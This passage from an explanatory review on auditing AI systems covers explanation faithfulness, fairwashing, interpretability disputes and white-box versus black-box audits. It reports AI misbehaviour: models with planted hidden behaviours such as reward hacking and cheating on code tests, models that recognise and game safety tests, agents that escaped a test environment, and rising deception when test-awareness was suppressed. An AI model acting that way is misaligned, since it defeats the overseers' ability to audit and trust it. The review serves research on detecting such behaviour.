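applicants or fewer are not enough, where *c₀* and *c₁* are fixed constants. With so little data, the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third. The theorem holds when *t* is below 1/48 and γ is below 1/3, and the explanations it uses are as simple as anchors. When the tolerances are small, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. The reason is that only people who land in a region can show whether its rule is right, and in a small region there are hardly any.

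A second theorem shows that an auditor can succeed when the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the applicants into two groups and uses the second group to check the explanations given to the first. If *a* is the tolerance for the threshold and *b* the tolerance for the final estimate, then, apart from constants and logarithms, this takes at most

1/*b*² + 1/(λγ²*a*²)

applicants. The dependence on λ is again about 1/λ, so locality largely determines whether the audit is feasible.

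The share of applicants in each region shrinks quickly as inputs are added. Suppose that applicants are spread evenly over the full range of every input, and that each region covers half of each range. With three inputs, a region holds one eighth of all applicants, or about 125 out of 1,000. With 30 inputs, it holds (1/2)³⁰ of them, or about one in a billion. Even with a million applicants, there is about a 99.9% chance that the region would contain only the person who got the letter. The lender could then put any rule in the letter that fits this one person, and nobody could contradict it.

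Real applicants cluster, so real regions may contain more people than this. But a provider can't always choose larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a simple model whose decision depends only on which of three nested spheres a point lies on. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. For 30 inputs, this is about one in 69 trillion. They expect image explanations to have a similar problem, while anchors on small tables of data can be large enough to check.

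They conclude that groups of users can't guarantee that explanations of complex models are true, and that only an auditor with more access might. An examiner who can submit test applications can invent applicants inside the region instead of waiting for real ones to fall there. The number of invented applicants needed to estimate how often the rule fails doesn't grow with the number of inputs. However, many of them may be unlike anyone who would really apply.

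Even an explanation that passes this check may not be useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a tautology can be perfectly faithful and still add nothing to the prediction. An example is "You were refused because your score was too low."

### Choosing among true explanations

Companies can use explanations to make a model look fairer than it is, which researchers call fairwashing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments showing that several common types of explanation can be used this way. Methods for detecting fairwashing exist, but they can't rule it out in general.

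Explanations are hard to check partly because there is usually no single correct explanation to compare them with. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider whose interests conflict with the recipient's can exploit this to give explanations that nobody can contest. The provider might not have to say anything false.

In an example from Hinns and colleagues, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations that change as few inputs as possible, so he should have given her the explanation that changed only her sex. Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks above it by the provider's real criterion.

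With full access to the stated procedure, one of the three levels of access studied, an auditor can rerun it and check whether each explanation ranks first. In one experiment, a provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but was avoiding any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. None of the first ten explanations broke the stated rule, but eight of the first 100 did. The formula for random pairs also applies here. If 8% of explanations break the rule, ten random cases have a 43% chance of including none of them, while 36 cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

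Even a complete match would show only that the explanations are consistent with the stated procedure. The provider could have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

An auditor with partial access may not know, for example, which random numbers the explanation method used. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any input and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run's explanations had fewer changes on average, so an auditor can't identify cherry-picking just by looking for unusually complicated explanations. Hinns and colleagues also prove that detection is impossible if the auditor sees only the explanations and there are no limits on which models, methods and criteria the provider might have used.

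One recommendation is to use standard, reproducible procedures for explanations rather than try to detect manipulation afterwards. A lender that has to commit to an explanation method in advance has less freedom to choose a convenient one later.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a lender could prove that it kept to such a procedure. The lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and to the settings of its explanation method, a version of LIME. With each decision, it sends the customer an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the method correctly on the committed model. LIME relies on random points near the customer's input, so the lender and the customer each supply part of the random number that generates them, to keep either from choosing the points alone.

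For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof for a standard LIME explanation took at most about a minute and a half to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. With such a proof, each customer can check their own explanation without seeing anyone else's, which solves a problem that applicants couldn't solve by comparing letters. The proof doesn't show that LIME describes the model well. *ExpProof* acknowledges that the proof also can't help if somebody designed the model itself to produce harmless-looking explanations of biased decisions.

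### Explanations that ignore the model

An explanation can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive. For example, people tend to trust a saliency map, one of the shaded images mentioned earlier, when it outlines the object neatly, but simple edge-detection software can produce a neat outline without using the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. Researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and make the map again. The random network has lost everything it learned, so a useful map should change. For a linear model, an explanation that consists of the weights passes automatically, because new weights give a new explanation. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable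 AI* (2024) reports that some well-known methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that didn't depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passed could depend on the task. It used images with more than one object, so a good map had to highlight the object that determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. The paper still accepted that an explanation must depend on the model, but the original failures may have been due as much to the test images as to the methods.

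Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to maps from a newer type of image model. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights in some way, so researchers now also test explanations by intervening on the model. If an explanation marks a part of the network as important, they disable or replace that part and check whether the output changes as predicted.

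### Auditing claims about mechanisms

Stronger tests are especially important in mechanistic interpretability, where an explanation may be a long argument about thousands of weights. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that regulators and companies can't rely on such explanations until the field has a standard way to check them. Their main example is a dispute about one very small network.

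The network learns to combine reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, and doing any two in sequence has the same effect as doing a single one. Given the two, the network must output that single reordering. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices.

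In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design and task but reached what they called "completely different conclusions". They found neurons that sort reorderings into sets, such as all those that move the first object to fifth place. Each neuron helps rule out some answers, and together they leave only the right one. Stander and colleagues wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

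Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), and the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues noticed rearrange this set. Some rearrangements leave a given vector in place, which produces the sets that Stander and colleagues saw.

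Wu and colleagues tested this explanation instead of asking readers to judge it by how convincing it sounded. They turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of reorderings. The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, one run is enough to check it. The program then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the ideal ones. If the explanation is wrong or leaves too much out, this distance is large and the guarantee is useless.

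Wu and colleagues tested 100 trained networks. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and on average it took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks differed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. A program based only on the account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed nothing for any network, but Wu and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence against that account, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves further choices.

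The dispute also shows that an explanation can pass intervention tests and still be wrong. Stander and colleagues had intervened on their network extensively, and the results seemed to support their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the explanation didn't fit, and the results still seemed to support it. Failing such a test, however, is strong evidence against an explanation.

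Lan and colleagues blame the original disagreement partly on inconsistent methods. They propose that researchers try their method on random networks, report cases where it fails, test it on new kinds of data, and intervene on the parts of the network they identify. These are sensible minimum standards, but they might not have settled this dispute, since Stander and colleagues had already done the interventions. Settling it took a more complete explanation and a stricter test. Other disputes may be harder to settle, because different circuits can sometimes match the same behaviour equally well.

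Lan and colleagues mainly propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a normal paper. The guidelines would develop from these discussions. Software would also record which claims depend on which evidence, and would warn anyone following a claim if an assumption behind it turned out to be false. Lan and colleagues compare the guidelines to MIAME, a standard for reporting certain genetic experiments so that others can interpret and reproduce them.

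To address possible concerns that it is too early for standards or that standards will discourage new ideas, Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise, and that passing them shouldn't count as proof that a study is right. That makes the platform closer to continuous peer review than to an audit, at least until the field agrees on criteria and someone independent applies them. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues accept that thorough checks could be too expensive for the largest models.

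## Does looking inside a model help auditors in practice?

An auditor who can't rely on a developer's explanations may want to inspect the model's internals directly. Developers resist because outsiders who see a model's parameters might leak them, so it matters how much auditors gain from this access. The argument for access is strong in principle, but in experiments, tools that examine a model's internals have helped only sometimes, and well-designed questioning has often helped more.

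### The case for access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. The auditor may miss rare failures, and has to guess which inputs to try, so is likely to overlook problems that nobody thought of. A developer that knows the test inputs in advance can also prepare the system to pass. For example, a lender that expects paired applications differing only in postcode could recognise such pairs and give both the same score, without changing how it scores real applicants.

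Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. An auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell what would happen if someone removed the filter.

White-box access allows stronger tests. Gradients show how small changes to an input would change the output, so software can use them to adjust the input step by step until the model fails. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the result on those closed models. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether a harmful ability the developer suppressed comes back.

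Interpretability is a third use of the access. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it treats conservatives and liberals alike, but it might treat them differently in the next conversation. If a classifier trained on the model's internal activity can't predict whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model won't pander to political views, because it may not represent them at all. It still isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

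Access to training data and documents helps in other ways. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

To limit leaks, auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work at the developer's offices. One precedent for on-site work is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. But being on site doesn't guarantee useful access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven agreed questions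 and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that queries have advantages too, since they work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues don't want auditors to give up queries. Their paper lists what more access makes possible but doesn't measure how much better auditors do with it.

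### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can measure whether looking inside a model helps auditors by running an auditing game, in which they give a model a secret behaviour and ask someone who doesn't know the secret to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one with four teams. The secret was a tendency towards reward hacking, which means getting good scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that could only query the model did not find it, while a team with the model's weights and training data did.

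This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one losing team is very little evidence. The teams that had the weights also had the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. A team might have found the secret by reading the data without looking inside the model.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so that researchers can repeat the game thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models rarely reveal their behaviour when asked. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in whether the researchers planted it with documents describing it or with example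 conversations, and in how resistant they made the model to revealing it.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. In most of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. At the end it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them is right. With 16 runs on each of 56 models, every configuration gets 896 attempts. A selection of the results:

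| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | The model continues plain text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | An automated tester supplies records of its own conversations with the model | 30.9% |
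| Honesty steering | Software alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

"Assisted" means a helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the same three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. So the largest gains in the experiment came from better use of access the investigator already had.

The five white-box tools did less well. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker resistance to confessing, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, or about 15 more successes in 224 attempts. Assisted text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the same weaker resistance that were trained with conversations, the white-box tools changed the average by less than a percentage point. On the models with stronger resistance, average success was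 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

These tools do sometimes help the investigator find a planted behaviour. One such behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because the tool showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words, but in 15 with assisted prefilling, which does not look inside the model.

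The three best tools in AuditBench need control over the raw text that the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. A developer could grant an outside auditor "black-box access" without that control, and the auditor would then be back at about 35%.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced relevant evidence without helping the investigator succeed. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

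The investigator may hardly use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have said anyway, so the investigator learned little.

A tool can also mislead the investigator. Models under honesty steering often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these leads instead of asking better questions. Because the investigator's time is limited, such false leads can make using a tool worse than using none.

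An auditor with good evidence may still not think of the right hypothesis. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. Someone who already suspected cheating would have understood the clue immediately.

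The gap also appears with black-box tools. Petri's summaries explicitly described one model growing more enthusiastic over the course of conversations, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may narrow the gap, but it hasn't closed so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that current mechanistic tools such as activation oracles still don't give investigator agents clear gains.

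### When the outputs already contain the answer

Several studies from autumn 2026 also found little benefit from internal access, and most were about things that show up in a model's outputs.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) found that a language model auditing small networks needed to run calculations but did not need access to the weights. The networks predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage, and the model, GPT-6 Astra, had to find a relationship planted in each. In one, for example, risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. On networks of 3,457 and 38,401 weights, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs when its calculation tool contained the weights and in all 12 when the tool returned only the network's predictions. With the weights but no tool, it was already unreliable at 3,457 weights.

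The stroke study described earlier, in which Liu and Yang had Astra find planted flaws through queries alone, had a similar result. When they also loaded the weights of two unflawed networks into the tool, the fit between Astra's description and the network (R²) rose only from 0.947 to 0.951.

That study also shows a drawback of auditing this way, because Astra reported far more than the planted flaws. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but very small, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which helps an auditor, but the lists were even longer for unflawed models, and someone has to check them. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of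 flaw to look for, which a real auditor may not know.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied a poisoning attack in which someone adds a few examples to the training data so that the model inserts chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever it does one kind of task. The auditor has to identify that task from a list of 141. By comparing the model's next-word probabilities with those of the original model before fine-tuning, they ranked the right task in their top three for 73 of 108 poisoned models. When they compared the two models' internal activity instead, they did so for only 25 or 29, depending on which part they read.

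The internal signals did much better when the researchers could also compare against clean models fine-tuned on the same task. The right task then ranked in the top three for all 108. However, an auditor would rarely have such clean models. Sun and colleagues also tried one of these signals on three clean models trained on the task, and it ranked the task first there too, so it was detecting that a model had learned the task, whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

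The method that Sun and colleagues call black-box needs grey-box access to word probabilities, as well as access to the original model. The study therefore supports giving auditors limited extra access, even though it found no benefit from reading the model's internals.

### When the outputs don't contain it

Goyal and colleagues used the same method to test three audit tasks and got a different result for each. For each task, they trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many layers of the audited model the auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

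The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large. Goyal and colleagues expected this, because the outputs alone determine the gap.

In the second task, the developer might be cheating by returning the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the auditor saw only a yes-or-no prediction, its score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score and then its internal layers raised this to about 0.69 on average, which is still far from reliable.

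The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that layer and 100 example conversations did slightly better (0.92) than one with 3,000 conversations and no layers (0.90). However, the auditors had learned from models instructed to lie. On kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and for one kind, more access made detection slightly worse. The 0.67 is more relevant to a regulator, who doesn't know in advance how a model will lie.

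So access to a model's internals matters most when the outputs don't settle the question, as when an auditor needs to know whether a response is genuine. But it can also help when a problem is visible in the outputs. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in medical language models, all of them visible in the models' answers: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor then investigated 163 models. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The auditor did well without these tools when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so reading what the model writes may be enough in such cases.

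### Internal evidence in reports

An auditor must also justify the conclusion in writing, and internal evidence can make a report look better supported than it is. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. The passages and instructions stayed the same, but some reports drew on notes about the text and others on records of a second model's internal activity as it read the passage.

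With the internal records, the average number of citations per report rose from 3.9 to 10.1. But reviewers gave these reports lower scores for tying claims to the passage (3.25 instead of 4.52 out of 5) and found more misuse of evidence. Reports with both kinds of evidence scored slightly higher on usefulness than reports with the notes alone, though reviewers still found misused evidence in them more often.

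Yoo then swapped the internal records so that each report was written with those of a different passage. The reports cited the irrelevant records almost as often as the correct ones. Of the 60 reports, 39 were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion was sensible would have missed this misuse.

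The experiment isn't a fair test of white-box audits in general, because the task was to interpret a text, and another model's internal activity has little bearing on what a law says. The swap is still a useful check for other audits. If a report expresses just as much confidence with someone else's evidence, its own evidence contributed little to that confidence.

Developers can freely look inside their own models, so their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's tests, should contain some of the best examples of how internal evidence is used. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried using sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and attribution graphs (maps of how internal features influence one another and the output) to investigate the model's behaviour. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports interpretability analyses indicating that the model represented some of its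 reckless actions as transgressive. The actions were already visible in the model's behaviour, but the analyses make them look less like accidents.

Looking inside the model came closer to changing a conclusion in the case of Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, its deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look more honest than it was. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but still released the model. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents it had disclosed, not because of something it had seen inside the model.

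In these examples, evidence from inside the models changed how Anthropic understood a behaviour more than it changed what Anthropic decided to do. The examples are also Anthropic's accounts of its own models, and an outside auditor would need similar access to check them.

### Planted behaviours and better tools

Nearly all of these experiments use planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's gains on them carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which white-box tools may detect more easily than a bad behaviour that developed gradually throughout training. If so, even the rise from 40.2% to 46.9% overstates how much these tools help with natural behaviours.

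But planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to read. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks and found that training had damaged some of them. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, revealed more in the models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An undamaged commercial model might therefore be easier to read than a damaged test model. Among their medical models, those closer to the original revealed more about the racial bias but less about the gender bias. There is no simple way to correct the published figures for these effects. Researchers keep using planted behaviours because, with natural ones, they have no known answer to check an auditor's findings against.

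The other objection is that results from today's tools may not show how useful access could eventually be. In AuditBench, three of the five white-box tools read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special situations. The jump from 35% to 58% for text completion came from better tool design with the same access, and white-box tools might improve in the same way. That possibility is a reason for more research, though it isn't evidence that they will improve.

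AuditBench also tested only some of the methods covered by Casper and colleagues' argument. Its white-box tools read or steer a model's internal activity, but the argument also covers gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a promising fine-tuning method. Training a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it and the examples don't closely match it. The auditor therefore avoids a long search for the right question. Nobody has yet compared the method with other ways of auditing, and so far it has worked only in controlled settings. An auditor who may only send queries couldn't use it, but one who can fine-tune the model wouldn't need to understand its internals.

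## Why can these properties not simply be measured?

People usually have broader questions about a real model than whether it has one particular hidden behaviour. They want to know whether it relies on real causes, is fair, will stay robust when inputs or conditions change, and deserves trust. The most basic reason measurement alone can't settle these questions is that nobody has written down exactly what to measure.

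### Incomplete specifications

Measuring accuracy requires only the model's predictions and the right answers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that it is much less clear how to score a hiring algorithm for being ethical or legal. If someone could write that score as a formula, developers could train the model to optimize it, and the problem would largely disappear.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call this an *incompleteness* in how people have formalised the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A lender is uncertain whether an applicant will repay, but it can estimate an 8% chance of default and check the estimate, since about 80 of 1,000 similar borrowers should default. More data will improve the estimate. If a regulator tells the lender to treat applicants fairly, the lender might ban ethnicity as an input but forget about postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. More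 data would help it check the ban more precisely, but wouldn't show that the ban should also cover postcodes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five scenarios in which this happens:

- *Scientific understanding.* A researcher wants knowledge from a model, but nobody has a complete statement of what knowledge is. The best the researcher can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge.
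- *Safety.* Nobody can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail, so no set of tests covers them all.
- *Ethics.* A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Even if developers protect particular groups, they may miss other biases. Nobody set out to build gender bias into word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and people noticed it only afterwards.
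- *Mismatched objectives.* A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- *Trade-offs between objectives.* Privacy and prediction quality can compete even if both have exact definitions, and someone may have to decide case by case how much of one to give up. Measures of fairness can conflict with each other in the same way.

Some of these properties are easier to specify than others. A lender can state exactly what it means for a decision to be robust to an error of 0.1 in the reported income, but not to whatever happens next year. Trustworthiness is probably the hardest to specify, because it depends on what people are trusting the system to do.

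According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, interpretability is a popular fallback for criteria that nobody can fully write down. If a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs to explain itself. Aircraft collision avoidance works without explanations because engineers have studied and validated it thoroughly, and research on fairness and privacy advanced without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions.

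The fallback relies on people recognising a problem that they couldn't have specified in advance, which they can often do. A regulator who had never thought about postcodes might object immediately to a letter saying that the postcode took two points off. But an examiner who doesn't know that the town's districts divide along ethnic lines could read the same letter and see nothing wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a trained model can reveal that it relies on a misleading signal. They planted such signals in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation, which pointed to influential inputs, human concepts or influential training examples. None was effective when the user didn't already know what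 the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The explanations based on influential inputs could also indicate that a model relied on a misleading signal when it did not.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common score for how well different kinds of explanation can reveal an unknown signal, and argues that some may be effective. But a good score for a method doesn't give the examiner any local knowledge. The fallback is most convincing when the person reading the explanation knows the subject well enough to be surprised by it.

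### Finite tests

Suppose people do agree on an exact standard, for instance that a chatbot must give dangerous instructions in no more than one in a million conversations. The formula for random pairs gives the number of tests needed to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ 2,995,731.

To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails in at most one conversation in a million, an auditor needs about three million independent tests without a single failure. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim. Someone also has to grade the answers, and if grading software wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, people have to check about 3,000 false alarms. Even then, a popular chatbot that just meets this standard would fail about 100 times a day if it had 100 million conversations a day.

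Tests are rarely independent. An auditor might produce three million prompts by writing 1,000 templates and filling in each one 3,000 ways. If all versions of a template pass or fail together, the auditor has only 1,000 independent tests. Even if every prompt passes, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, whereas three million independent tests could rule out rates above about 0.0001%.

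The stroke study by Liu and Yang shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It included three runs on each of 24 models, and the three runs on each model always agreed. Liu and Yang therefore counted 24 results rather than 72, which gave a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the AI auditor's success rate. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 88% to 99%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the system will face. OpenAI describes the usual pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real prompts chosen to be difficult. Difficult prompts help find failures, but the failure rate on them isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

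Finite testing is much less of a problem for averages. A few thousand applications are enough to estimate a gap in approval rates between two districts. But finite testing is a serious problem for claims that something never or almost never happens, which include many claims about safety and robustness.

### Change after the test

Even a good random sample comes from past cases, and future cases may differ. Suppose a loan model makes wrong predictions for 2% of salaried applicants and 12% of self-employed ones. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If the self-employed share rises to 40% next year, the overall error rate doubles to 6%, even though the model and its error rate for each group are unchanged.

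The lender can correct for this if it knows the new mix of applicants, but not if the inputs themselves start to mean something different. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that people can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same. Their scores rise, but they are no more likely to repay. FICO and the credit-reporting company Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings. Some ways of raising a score do make people better able to repay, so the lender can't ignore every improvement.

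In other cases, using the model makes its predictions wrong. The same article describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A test on past records would support the prediction, because asthma patients had died less often. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients might get less treatment, and more of them might die.

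Deploying a model can also hide its mistakes. The lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but never whether the people it refused would have. If the model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one district, the lender's new records will contain no evidence of this. To check, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some losses and wait to see who repaid.

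### Rice's theorem

An auditor cannot replace tests with software that reads any program and proves how it will behave, because no such software can exist in general. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

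The proof is short for a simple case. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given loan program ever approves an applicant. For an arbitrary program P, they could write a new loan program that first runs P and then approves everybody. The new program approves someone if P finishes, and never answers anyone if P runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A similar construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

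The theorem is only about procedures that must work for *every* program. It does not rule out proofs about a particular program, such as an AI system, or a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". One such checker is the program that guaranteed a minimum accuracy for some of the reordering networks and nothing for about half of them.

The theorem also doesn't make the properties of a fixed, finite neural network undecidable, though checking them can take too much computation to be practical. A network with inputs of a fixed size performs a fixed number of calculations and always finishes. Computers store each input in a limited number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible inputs, and in principle someone could try them all. In practice, even a small network can have too many. Three 32-bit inputs have 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which would take about 2.5 trillion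 years to try at a billion a second. Software can sometimes prove a property without trying every input, though this can also take a great deal of computation for large networks.

Rice's theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. A checker that decides whether the agent's code could ever delete a customer's files would have to handle almost any program. The theorem doesn't strictly apply even here, because a real computer has finite memory, but it has far too many possible states to check one by one. It is usually easier to deny the agent permission to delete files and then verify that the restriction works.

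### Models that recognise tests

A loan model with three weights processes a test application like any other, but a large language model may pick up clues that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

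The highest recent figure comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model may have considered this without concluding that it was being evaluated, so the figure doesn't mean that it recognised the test in 96% of runs.

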